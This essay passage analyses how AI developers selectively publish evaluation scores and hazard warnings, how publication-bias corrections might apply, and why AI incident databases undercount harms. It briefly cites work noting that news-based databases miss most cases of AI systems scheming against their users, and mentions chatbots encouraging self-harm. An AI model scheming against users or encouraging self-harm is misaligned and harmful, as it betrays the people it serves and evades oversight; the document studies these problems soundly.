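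Selection can work the other way for results that advertise a company's prospects. Ding cites Heinle and colleagues (2025), who found that firms with stronger long-term prospects had more reason to publish earnings forecasts, even though this attracted competitors. If AI developers behave similarly, the most advanced ones may be overrepresented among published capability scores and underrepresented among published hazard warnings. Ding notes that the pattern for warnings would reverse if a laboratory's lead were too large to overcome. News of its progress would then discourage its competitor, so advanced laboratories would be more willing than less advanced ones to issue warnings.

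Outsiders could easily miss a change in this kind of selection. If the value of publishing a warning rises from about 2.5 to 4 units in the example, laboratories publish more warnings, and the chance that the competitor speeds up after each one rises from 38% to 61%. But advanced laboratories publish 60% of the warnings in both cases. Their share also stays at 60% when laboratories can warn defenders confidentially instead. Advanced laboratories then send about a third of their reports confidentially, and the chance that a public warning makes the competitor speed up falls to 8%. A laboratory that publishes nothing may then have already told the people who can fix the problem.

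These numbers are illustrative, and Ding has no data on how often real laboratories withhold warnings. Ding's model also leaves out the benchmark results that Anthropic published with its warning in April. Because of those results, competitors didn't have to guess at the AI system's abilities.

### When only part of the evidence is missing

Developers usually have many results and can choose which to publish. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023) studies a sender who can drop any observations from a large dataset but can't alter the rest. The reader sees how many observations the sender submitted, but not how many the sender had.

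Suppose again that a safe model passes 90% of its tests and a hazardous one 50%, and that there are so many tests that luck hardly matters. If a developer publishes 900 passes and 100 failures and has left no results out, the report proves that the model is safe. But a developer that has run 1,800 tests on a hazardous model will have 900 passes and 900 failures, and can produce the same report by deleting 800 of the failures.

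The reader therefore has to judge how many tests the developer might have run. Suppose every developer runs either 1,000 or 1,800 tests, regardless of whether its model is safe or hazardous, and the prior odds of safety are even. If both numbers of tests are equally common, the report is as likely to come from a hazardous model as from a safe one, and the probability of safety stays at 0.5. If only one developer in ten runs 1,800 tests, the probability of safety rises to 0.9.

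A developer that has run 1,800 tests on a safe model can publish 1,620 passes, which no developer with a hazardous model can match. But a developer with a safe model and only 1,000 tests suffers, because readers still doubt it even though it publishes everything. Gao finds this pattern more generally: voluntary disclosure benefits senders with plenty of data and something to hide, and harms those with good results but little data.

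A developer imitating a safe model would publish as many failures as a safe model would have, so the 100 published failures don't show that the report is complete. With pass/fail data, a reader can judge the report by the number of passes and ignore the pass rate. If the reader knows how many tests there were, they can tell that results were deleted, and unraveling returns. Knowing the number of tests is enough here because the reader also knows what the developer wants and can work out the reporting rule. It wasn't enough in the opening example, where developers following rules B and C ran the same number of tests but reported them differently.

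Jiang analyses a more restricted kind of deletion. A new hedge fund trades with its own money for a while, then shows outside investors the most recent part of its record. Investors don't know when trading began, so the manager can leave out early losses. Jiang shows that the manager may still include some of them, and that investors will think no better or worse of the fund for it. Readers are in the same position as those investors when an AI developer publishes an agent's error log from a date of its own choosing, so a few embarrassing entries at the start don't prove that the developer is being candid.

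### Further tests, and tests that nobody ran

A developer that commits in advance to publishing one test may still run others in private. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who does this and then publishes only the additional results that help its case. The paper mentions the drug company Merck, which ran further trials of its painkiller Vioxx after approval and delayed releasing data that linked the drug to heart problems.

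One of their examples translates easily to AI. Suppose a regulator bans a model if the probability that it is safe is below 1/3, allows unrestricted use if it is above 2/3, and allows limited use in between. After the registered test, the probability is 1/2. The developer would now like to run a decisive test in private and publish the result only if the model turns out to be safe. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 60% chance that the developer was able to run such a test. If nothing more appears, the probability of safety falls to

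(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 0.29

The regulator will then ban the model, even if the developer could not have run another test. If the registered test had left the probability at 3/4, the developer would already have been allowed unrestricted use and would have had nothing to gain from a second test. The lack of a second result is therefore more suspicious when the first result was middling than when it was strong.

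This problem disappears if the regulator knows the maximum number of further tests the developer could have run. If the limit is two, the developer can run two worthless tests and publish both, which proves that it has hidden nothing. However, many AI tests need only a computer and some time, so a regulator would find it hard to establish such a limit.

A developer may also prefer not to find out a result. In Dye's model, whether a result exists is independent of what it would be. Escudé instead lets the sender, here the developer, choose in private what to learn. If the sender can prove good news, sceptical readers end up knowing everything the sender knows, but the sender can still influence them by choosing what not to learn.

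Suppose a regulator approves a model if the probability that it is safe is at least 0.5, and initially puts that probability at 0.3. A perfect test would get 30% of models approved. A lenient test that passes every safe model and three in seven hazardous ones would get 60% approved, because a pass raises the probability to exactly 0.5. Even if the developer publishes every result from the lenient test, half of the approved models will be hazardous. Escudé finds that the reader does best when the sender can prove only conclusive good news, because the sender then has a reason to learn the whole truth.

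### Do readers notice what is missing?

Unraveling depends on readers lowering their estimates when they hear nothing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game in which senders chose whether to disclose private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld. Senders' expectations about receivers were accurate on average and strongly related to how much the senders withheld.

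Enke's experiment shows in more detail how people go wrong when they see only part of the evidence. Participants earned money for accurately estimating the average of six numbers drawn by a computer, each of them 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. For the 74 participants in the main condition, the computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess, and added others only if there were fewer than three to show. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start. The 38 participants in a separate control group also saw a stand-in for each hidden number, which was 70 if the number was below 100 and 130 if it was above.

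In one task, the visible numbers were 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. A participant who had guessed "above 100" could infer that the two hidden numbers were below 100, and therefore about 70 each, which makes the average of all six 110. The control group's mean answer was 110, and the main group's was 119.

On a scale where 0 is the correct inference and 1 is ignoring the hidden numbers completely, participants in the main condition scored on average 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the control group across eight tasks. This average combines two kinds of people. About half of participants answered consistently enough for Enke to classify them, and 87% of those either made the correct inference or ignored the hidden numbers completely.

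Further experiments suggest that many participants never thought about the hidden numbers. An on-screen reminder reduced the neglect by about half. But feedback on six earlier tasks made no difference, and people made the same mistake when the computer hid numbers at random, which left no bias to correct. They also neglected hidden numbers more when the visible ones were harder to average. A reader working through a long system card may be distracted in the same way, although Enke didn't test this. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) also found strong evidence of selection neglect in an investment game where people learned from others' outcomes.

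Selection neglect stops unraveling partway. Return to the case in which everybody knows that the developer has a safety score. Suppose a fraction n of readers ignore silence and stay at 0.5, while the rest correctly estimate t/2, and the developer cares about the average of all these estimates. The lowest published score is then

t = n / (1 + n)

With n = 0.5, the middle of Enke's range, developers hide every score below 0.33. Careful readers should estimate a silent developer's score at 0.17 rather than 0, because less careful readers give developers with mediocre results a reason to stay silent too. These figures are only a rough illustration, since the value of n comes from people estimating averages in a laboratory.

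Critics can help by publishing the results that a developer leaves out, but only under certain conditions. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, consider two advocates with opposite aims and a reader who averages whatever they publish. They regard this reader as an extreme case, since participants in the experiments showed some scepticism, though too little. In their example, a fifth of all observations are 9s and the rest are 4s, so the true average is 5. One advocate publishes only 9s and the other only 4s. If both have the same number of slots and must leave a slot empty when they withhold an observation, there will be four times as many 4s as 9s, and the reader will arrive at 5. If each can fill all its slots with the observations it prefers, the reader will arrive at 6.5. AI developers and their critics are generally in the second situation, since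 neither has to leave a gap when it withholds a result.

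## Can publication-bias corrections be applied to AI evaluations?

Medical researchers and psychologists faced the problem of missing results long before AI developers did. Journals prefer striking findings, so published studies tend to make a drug or theory look better than the full set of studies would. Statisticians call this publication bias. Most of their corrections rely on patterns in many published results to infer the reporting rule, whereas in disclosure models the rule follows from the reporter's incentives.

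### The file-drawer number

In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed a check for researchers who combine several published studies and find a statistically significant effect. They calculate how many unpublished studies, averaging no effect, would make the combined result no longer statistically significant. If this file-drawer number is very large, they conclude that publication bias can't explain the finding.

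Suppose there are k published studies and their results lie an average of Z̄ standard errors above zero. Adding m studies that average zero gives a combined result of kZ̄/√(k + m) standard errors. Setting this equal to 1.645, the usual 5% threshold, gives

m = k²Z̄²/2.706 − k

Rosenthal's formula estimates how many unpublished studies it would take to make a published finding insignificant, assuming the unpublished studies average zero. Scargle (1999), in *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference*, objects that they do not average zero if journals have already taken the best ones. In Scargle's example, researchers run 1,000 studies of an effect that doesn't exist, and journals publish only the 50 with z-scores above 1.645. Those 50 average 2.06, and the other 950 average −0.11. The formula gives about 3,900 unpublished studies, or 78 for each published one, but the 950 unpublished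 studies, 19 for each published one, are enough to cancel the finding.

Researchers still use Rosenthal's file-drawer number. *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025) calls two of its findings highly robust because their file-drawer numbers are 4,583 and 872. Yang and Chen's sensitivity curve avoids Rosenthal's mistake because it requires no assumption about the average of the hidden results.

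### The distribution of published results

Later methods start from a selection function, p(x), which is the probability that a result of x gets published. In Scargle's example it is 0 below 1.645 and 1 above. If a test of something with true value θ produces the result x with probability density f(x | θ), the density of published results is

g(x | θ) = p(x) × f(x | θ) / A(θ)

where A(θ) is the average of p(x) over all the results that θ could produce. In other words, A(θ) is the chance that a test leads to a publication when the true value is θ. Halving p(x) everywhere also halves A(θ) and leaves g unchanged. Published results can therefore show how much more likely one result is to be published than another, but not how many results are missing.

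Suppose a developer reports that its model leads a competitor's by 4.2 points, with a standard error of 2 points. The lead is 2.1 standard errors, just past the common threshold of 1.96. Suppose also that the developer publishes every lead above the threshold and a tenth of all other results. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) corrects such a result by finding the true lead for which half of all published results would be lower than the reported one.

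Here that value is a true lead of 0.9 standard errors. The measured lead would then exceed 1.96 standard errors with probability 0.145, so the chance of publication would be 0.145 + 0.1 × 0.855 = 0.230. The chance of a measured lead above the observed 2.1 standard errors would be 0.115, which is half of 0.230. The corrected lead is therefore 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points instead of 4.2. The 95% interval was 0.3 to 8.1 points and is now −1.4 to 7.1, so the lead is no longer significant.

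The corrected lead depends heavily on the selection function. It is 3.4 points if the developer publishes half of the results below the threshold, and about zero if it publishes only 1% of them. A lead of five standard errors would need almost no correction in any of these cases. For fields where publication depends only on significance, Andrews and Kasy similarly advise readers to take results at face value if they are very close to zero or more than about four standard errors away, and to adjust those around two downwards.

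A Bayesian reader doesn't always need this correction. If the developer would have kept testing until it had something to publish, a publication was certain, and the reader should update using g. This multiplies the ordinary likelihood ratio between two true values, θ₁ and θ₂, by A(θ₂)/A(θ₁), which counts against whichever value is more likely to produce a publishable result. But if the developer ran the test once and might have published nothing, the fact that it published is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of A(θ₁)/A(θ₂). The two factors cancel, so ordinary conditioning is correct, as it was for the developer that runs one known test and announces only passes. Andrews and Kasy use no prior, and their estimate is too high for half of published results and too low for the other half, whatever the true value.

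### How to estimate a selection function

Andrews and Kasy show that a selection function can be estimated from replications, which repeat a study's method on a new sample from the same population. Suppose originals and replications are equally precise. If journals published everything, a significant original with an insignificant replication would be as common as the reverse. If the first kind of pair instead occurs 100 times and the second 10 times, insignificant results must be a tenth as likely to be published as significant ones. This works only if publication depended on the original result and not on the replication, so it fails if replications are published only when they contradict the original.

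The evidence for selection is the imbalance between the two kinds of pair. A low replication rate is much less convincing, because weak studies of real effects often fail to replicate even if journals publish everything.

Their other method needs no replications, but it assumes that the true effects are unrelated to how precise the studies are. If so, the results of imprecise studies should look like those of precise ones with extra random error. Small effects would be statistically insignificant in the imprecise studies, so if they are missing there, the size of the gap shows how strong the selection was.

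| Research field | Data | Chance of publication for an insignificant result, relative to a significant one |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experiments | 18 studies | 2.9% from replications, 3.8% from precision |
| Psychology experiments | 73 studies | 0.9% from replications, 1.7% from precision |
| Minimum wages and employment | about 1,000 estimates from 37 studies | about 30% from precision |
| Deworming and children's weight | 22 estimates from 20 studies | 251% from precision, too uncertain to interpret |

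The psychology figures are for results that miss even the looser 10% threshold, and the minimum-wage figure is relative to significant findings that minimum wages reduce employment. The two methods agree closely in economics and psychology, which is reassuring. But the replicators in economics picked a significant finding from each paper, so the economics estimate reflects their choices as well as those of authors and journals. That estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 2.7 percentage points.

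The corrections changed many conclusions. In economics, 2 of the 18 confidence intervals included zero before correction, and 12 did after. Correction also reduced the estimated average effect of minimum wages on employment by about half.

### Bounds for an unknown selection function

A reader who can't estimate the selection function can still ask how bad the bias could be. Suppose there are many equally precise results, they follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and a share p of them gets published. The published average is most misleading if the published results are exactly the highest ones. It then exceeds the true average by

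s × φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / p

A standard normal draw falls below the point Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p, and φ is the height of the normal curve at that point.

| Share of results published | Largest possible bias |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20s |
| 0.7 | 0.50s |
| 0.5 | 0.80s |
| 0.3 | 1.16s |
| 0.1 | 1.75s |
| 0.05 | 2.06s |

Scargle's 50 published studies, which average 2.06, are the worst case when only 5% of studies are published. In AI, suppose published tests of a safeguard show that it raises the share of attacks blocked by 8 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between results. The true average is at least 6 points if nine in ten results were published, but it could be zero if only half were.

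Copas and Jackson extended the bound in 2004 to results that differ in precision. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models*, give it as

|bias| ≤ (Σ 1/σᵢ) / (Σ 1/σᵢ²) × φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / p

The sums run over the published results. For each result i, σᵢ² = sᵢ² + τ², where sᵢ is the result's standard error and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects. If all the σᵢ are equal, the first fraction is σ and the formula reduces to the earlier one. Larger tests shrink sᵢ but not τ, so they can't remove all of the possible bias. Even if developers measured every safeguard perfectly, they could still publish only the tests in which safeguards worked best.

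*Nonparametric worst-case bounds for publication bias* (Zhou, Huang and Hattori, 2023) applies the bound to 14 trials of a drug treatment for premature infants. Taken at face value, the trials show that the treatment reduced the odds of death by 38%. In the worst case, this result would lose statistical significance if about nine other trials had gone unpublished, which corresponds to a p of 0.6.

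Copas and Jackson assumed that more precise results are at least as likely to be published as less precise ones. Hu and colleagues show that this can be false when publication depends on significance. For example, a developer might publish a comparison only if its model is significantly ahead. If the model is really one point behind, a small benchmark with a standard error of 5 points will still show a significant lead about 3% of the time, while a large one with a standard error of 0.5 points almost never will. If many models are behind their competitors, imprecise results may therefore be more likely to be published.

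Hu and colleagues replace the Copas–Jackson assumption with a weaker one. They allow precision to make publication more likely when the true effect is above some value and less likely when it is below, or the other way round. The resulting bound has no simple formula, so they calculate it numerically. In most of their simulations, it was one to three times as wide as the Copas–Jackson bound. The Copas–Jackson bound often failed when selection depended on statistical significance. Even when true effects varied little and 70% of studies were published, the actual bias exceeded that bound in more than a tenth of simulated reviews in almost every case.

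Both bounds still require a value for p, which an outsider would have to guess for AI results.

### When corrections fail

Many reviews use quicker checks based on a funnel plot, which shows each result against its standard error. Egger's test checks whether less precise studies tend to report larger effects. The trim-and-fill method adds imaginary studies until the plot is symmetrical. *Z-Curve Plot* (2025) describes a simulation that began with 300 results and randomly dropped half of those that were insignificant or negative. Although 118 results were missing, the plot looked normal and Egger's test was not significant (p = 0.21).

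The checks can also give conflicting results. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) is a continually updated review of experiments on how much AI help improves people's performance. In October 2026, Egger's test showed larger reported improvements in smaller experiments (p < 0.001), but trim-and-fill added no missing experiments and left the estimate unchanged. Smaller experiments might have larger reported effects for reasons other than selection, so neither result establishes whether selection occurred.

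Some reviewers try several selection functions and average the results. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a review of how generative AI affects the learning of mathematics, combined six such functions with methods based on precision. The estimated probability of publication bias was 0.27. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.72, so even after correction the benefit could still be large or negligible.

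More elaborate models can fail in ways that are harder to notice. In 1979 the economist James Heckman proposed estimating two equations together, one for whether a result is observed and one for the result itself. The random parts of the two equations may be correlated, as they would be if a developer runs a quick private check and publishes a full evaluation only when the check goes well. Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested this approach on simulated data in which this correlation was 0.9. It worked well when the data included an instrument, meaning a variable that affects whether a result is observed but not the result itself. In regions where data were scarce, intervals designed to contain the truth 90% of the time did so 89% of the time.

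Without an instrument, the same procedure's intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. Another version of the model reached 85%, but only because its intervals were very wide. Its estimates were badly biased, and it put the correlation at 0.14 instead of 0.9. Howe also tried giving more weight to underrepresented kinds of data, using the exact probabilities of observation. Even with an instrument in the data, these intervals contained the true value just 43% of the time, compared with 64% with no correction. Reweighting can't help when the observed results in a group are unusually good for that group.

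### Can outside tests stand in for replications?

No published study appears to have estimated a reliable selection function for AI evaluation results. Howe came closest, using an archived copy of Papers with Code, a database of scores from machine-learning papers. For each task, Howe took the eight datasets with the most reported scores and modelled both the scores and whether a paper reported them. In eight of 13 attempts, the estimated correlation between the two was exactly 1 or −1, a sign that the data couldn't determine it. The other five estimates differed even in sign. One was 0.87, for a pair of image-recognition datasets, and another was −0.90, for machine translation. Howe calls the exercise "a methodological caution, not an estimate". Conference page limits and dataset release dates might serve as instruments, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

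Another approach is to use third-party tests, although most results in public collections come from a single party. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) collected 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, had run 13 of these benchmarks. Lin and Lin matched 824 of its scores to scores the developers had reported for the same model on the same benchmark.

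They used these pairs to study how much weight repeated measurements should get in an overall ranking, not to compare the two parties' scores. But the pairs could show how far each developer's scores tend to exceed an outsider's. They could also provide the data for Andrews and Kasy's replication method if the two parties had tested the models the same way and their errors were independent of each other.

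That second condition is a problem because an outsider who reruns a public benchmark generally uses the same questions. If a developer chose a variant that happened to suit those questions, it will probably do well again. Comparing the two scores can expose a lucky run or an unusually favourable prompt, but not luck with the questions, which affects both scores. To detect that, the outsider would need new questions of the same kind and difficulty.

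Third-party scores may be more useful where the developer reported nothing. When Lin and Lin added Artificial Analysis scores that had no counterpart from the developer, most were the first measurement of that model on that benchmark. A researcher could compare these with the 824 matched scores to see whether developers report less often when their models do badly. Suppose developers reported 80% of the scores on which a model did better than expected from its other results, and 40% of those on which it did worse. Developers would then be half as likely to report a poor result, whether because they withheld it or because they avoided the test. The researcher would need to exclude benchmarks that came out after the model and know how Artificial Analysis chose which models to test.

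Lin and Lin write that the reporting process behind their collection "remains unidentified", but they tested how much it might matter by deleting scores from a nearly complete table of 30 model configurations. A ranking based on a random quarter of the scores had a correlation of 0.17 with results they had set aside. The correlation fell to 0.11 when they made high scores much more likely to be kept, and to 0.07 when they favoured low scores. Giving less weight to similar benchmarks did not prevent the loss of correlation.

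### What AI results lack

Publication-bias corrections work best with many independent studies that each report an effect and its standard error. AI evaluations come from a small number of developers, each with its own reporting rule. In the case of deworming, 22 estimates were too few for a conclusion, and few developers have had that many results checked by outsiders. Pooling results across developers gives a larger sample, but the estimated reporting rule is then an average that perhaps none of them follows.

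Reports of AI evaluations often omit standard errors. For a simple accuracy score, a reader can estimate the standard error from the number of questions. The standard error of one model's lead over another is harder to estimate, because it also depends on how often the two models get the same questions right. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of methods for making AI systems more efficient, recorded whether reports claimed an improvement but not its size, so funnel plots weren't possible. The reviewers could only compare how often preprints and papers from named journals or conferences reported improvements.

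Even when standard errors are available, the method based on precision is doubtful for AI. It requires true effects to be unrelated to precision, but the hardest benchmarks are often small, and therefore imprecise, because experts have to write the questions. New models may also improve most on these benchmarks, since older models already score well on the easy ones. Small benchmarks would then show larger gains even if developers published everything.

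The scores in one report are also far from independent. In Lin and Lin's collection, 79 of the 148 benchmarks belong to families with several versions, and some benchmarks share questions. MMStar, a test of how well models understand images, takes 345 of its 1,500 questions from another benchmark, MathVista. Andrews and Kasy had a similar problem with the minimum-wage studies, many of which contained several estimates. They could allow for related errors, but their model is wrong if the decision to publish one estimate depends on the others in the same paper. A developer probably makes this kind of joint decision when choosing which benchmarks to put in a table.

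Differences in evaluation settings can look like selective reporting. Lin and Lin found unresolved differences in how developers had run 38 of the 148 benchmarks. When Kostiuk and Enevoldsen changed the instructions for embedding models, scores typically varied by 2–6% of their average, but by 30–45% for some combinations of model and task. One family of models had unusually low published scores on three tasks. An outsider who retested those models with other instructions would probably get higher scores, but this would not be evidence that the developer hides good results.

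There may also be no threshold like 1.96 at which publication suddenly becomes more likely. A developer might care more about beating the best published score or having the highest bar on a chart. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) analyses only results past the significance threshold and assumes they are all equally likely to be published. That assumption is plausible for medical abstracts, but not for a developer that has ten significant leads and advertises only the largest.

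### Learning a developer's discount

To predict what an outsider would find, a reader may need to know only how far the developer's scores have exceeded outsiders' scores on average, not the whole selection function. This average gap is the developer's discount.

Suppose the discount averages 2 points across all developers, with a standard deviation of 2, and that single gaps vary around a developer's own discount with a standard deviation of 3. For one developer, five independent comparisons show an average gap of 4 points. The best estimate is a weighted average of 2 and 4, with weights proportional to 1/2² = 0.25 for developers in general and 5/3² = 0.56 for this developer's record:

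(0.25 × 2 + 0.56 × 4) / (0.25 + 0.56) = 3.4

If the developer now reports a score of 80, the reader should expect an outsider to find about 76.6, give or take 3.2 points. Most of this uncertainty comes from variation in the gap between developer and outsider scores, so a longer record of past gaps would reduce it only slightly.

The five comparisons may all come from one release, with the same settings and the same people deciding what to publish. In the extreme case, they contain no more information than a single comparison. The weight on the developer's record then falls to 1/3² = 0.11, and the estimated discount falls to 2.6 points. The number of separate releases therefore matters more than the number of benchmarks.

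A discount combines hidden selection with differences in test settings, and it depends on who does the retesting. Türkoğlu's example of good practice is the report on the model Mistral 7B, whose developer used its own software to rerun every competing model. Such reruns could help readers learn about the competitors' discounts, but a developer has a reason to publish the ones that make its competitors look worse. Such selective publication would violate the condition that publication must not depend on the replication.

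Past gaps are a guide to the next release only if the developer keeps the same reporting rule, no matter who does the retesting. A new competitor, a new legal department or a change in the benchmarks that customers care about could alter the rule without any public sign. Readers' corrections could also alter it. Andrews and Kasy warn journals not to adopt corrected significance thresholds for publication, because selection would shift to the new threshold and make the correction invalid. Similarly, a developer that knows readers will subtract 3.4 points has a reason to search for a variant that scores 3.4 points higher.

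## What do reported incidents say about how many there were?

Readers can notice when a developer leaves a well-known benchmark out of a report, but they can't tell when an incident is missing, because nobody has a full list of incidents to compare the reports with. Readers who want to know whether AI is causing more harm therefore tend to rely on the number of reports, which can rise while the number of incidents falls.

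### What goes into a count

Before an incident can appear in a count, somebody has to notice it and somebody has to report it. Let N be the true number of incidents, d the probability that somebody detects an incident, and r the probability that somebody reports it once detected. On average,

reports = N × d × r

Suppose there are 200 incidents in one year and 120 in the next. Between the two years, monitoring improves and a new reporting scheme starts:

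| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 200 | 120 |
| Probability of detection | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Probability of reporting, once detected | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Share of incidents reported | 10% | 50% |
| Reports | 20 | 60 |

Reports triple although incidents fall by 40%, and a reader who sees only the reports can't tell that incidents fell. If incidents happen independently, the number of reports follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the expected number of incidents times d times r. Any given count is equally probable under two combinations with the same product, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. For example, 60 reports are as probable with 600 expected incidents and a 10% chance that each is reported as with 120 expected incidents and a 50% chance. The count alone shows only that there were at least 60 incidents, provided the reports are true and no two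 describe the same case.

The true number of incidents depends on how much people use AI systems as well as on how dangerous the systems are. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two. In one case study, they estimated that Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024, and that the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million of them. For 2025, they estimated about 12 million such conversations, of which 4 million went badly in this way. The share that went badly therefore fell from 60% to 33%, while the number rose by two-thirds. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12.

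These estimates are rough because Mengesha and colleagues relied largely on figures that OpenAI published about its own users and models, and applied them to other companies' chatbots as well. Allowing for this kind of uncertainty, they estimate only a 59% probability that use rose while harm per conversation fell.

### Where the databases get their cases

The three best-known collections are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. All three rely mainly on news stories, as Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) explain in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*

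Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what to include. The database held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues examined it. 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of the submissions, and most of those who described their methods submitted articles they came across. The count could therefore change noticeably if a few volunteers lost interest. AIAAIC also takes voluntary submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025).

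The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then pick out incidents and "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to an incident. The monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues looked. Some incidents appear more than once, because the software may treat articles about the same event as separate events if they were published more than four days apart. In the self-harm study, matching entries rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

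Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps that an incident must pass to enter a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it and keep a record. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition. If 70% of cases pass each step, 12% end up in the database, compared with 26% if 80% pass each step. So small improvements at each step could double the count even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

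Some kinds of incident are much more likely than others to be reported. Mengesha and colleagues expect good coverage of sudden, dramatic harm to English speakers who can make themselves heard. They expect poor coverage of slow or scattered harm, such as a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) adds that news-based collections probably miss many technical incidents that don't kill anyone, including most cases of AI systems scheming against their users.

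The number of incidents linked to a company is also a poor guide to its safety. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares incidents with companies' financial filings, warns that the incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. In *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects failures of AI agents, companies with well-developed disclosure programmes are more visible, and a single research website supplied the largest block of records.

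Incident counts are difficult to compare over time because public interest in AI changes. More interest leads to more reports, but individual failures may become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that the second effect is probably much stronger, so that the databases increasingly understate harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes correcting for attention, measured with Google search data, and for the delay between an incident and its report. This may remove some of the swings in the counts, but it can't recover the kinds of incidents that never make the news.

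### Estimating what is on neither list

You can sometimes use two lists of incidents to estimate how many incidents are on neither. The method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. Epidemiologists use the method to estimate how many cases disease registries miss, and *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) adapts it to diagnoses that may be wrong.

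Suppose list A has 40 incidents, list B has 30, and 12 are on both. List A contains 12 of B's 30 incidents, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, the total is 40/0.4 = 100. In general,

estimated total = (incidents on A × incidents on B) / incidents on both

The two lists contain 58 different incidents between them, so about 42 are on neither. The estimate is imprecise with numbers this small. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small counts, gives a total of (41 × 31)/13 − 1 ≈ 97, with a 95% interval from about 65 to 129.

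The calculation assumes that an incident on B is no more likely than any other to be on A. Lists that draw on the same news stories violate this assumption. Suppose there were 1,000 incidents, only 100 made the news, and both lists came entirely from news stories. The lists could still have 40 and 30 incidents, with 12 in common. The estimate of 100 would be right for the incidents in the news but would leave out the other 900. If the most widely covered incidents were also more likely to be on each list, the lists might share 20 incidents, and the estimate would fall to 60.

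Mistakes in matching can instead make the estimate too high. If an analyst fails to recognise three of the 12 shared incidents because the two lists describe them differently, the estimate rises to 133.

Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate for AI incident databases. Researchers have combined the databases for other purposes, but they tend not to report how many incidents the databases share. Popchanovska and colleagues left duplicates in their 9,705 entries from the three databases. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, removed duplicates and assigned each of 1,331 incidents involving children to a single database: 1,143 to the OECD, 141 to AIAAIC and 47 to the AI Incident Database. A capture-recapture estimate would require the number of incidents shared by each pair of databases, and it would probably still be too low because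 the databases share so many sources.

The closest application to AI is Theodoro's *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), which tries to count an agent's actions when its logs are incomplete. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions and, in the main test, briefly shut down the software that forwards log records, so some records were lost. A separate program kept the true count. When Theodoro compared the logs with a record of what the agents had changed by the end of the session, the 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. (Another 23 were excluded because of problems with the runs.) With the two activity logs alone, the interval contained the true count in only 10 of the 277. Both logs lost records in the same outages, so comparing them revealed little about what was missing.

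In simulations, Theodoro also made the logs 20% more likely to lose actions that the final record couldn't show. Only 19% of the intervals then contained the true count, and because they were barely wider than before, an analyst looking at the result would have had no warning. For AI incidents, a list from a different kind of source, such as insurance claims or a survey of users, would therefore be more useful than another database built from the news.

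In medicine, the share of cases that go unreported can be large, and it varies widely. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had measured how many drug side effects went unreported. The median was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Sixty reports would mean 1,000 cases if 94% went unreported, about 330 if 82% did, and 3,000 if 98% did. A case count estimated from the average of other reporting systems may therefore be off by a factor of three or more, and no such average exists for AI incidents.

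### When reporting becomes compulsory

Some reporting is now compulsory. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" involving the most advanced models within 15 days of discovering them, according to Counsel Stack, which reproduces the law's text. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" involving general-purpose models that pose systemic risks.

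| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No, but a summary is due each year from 2027 |
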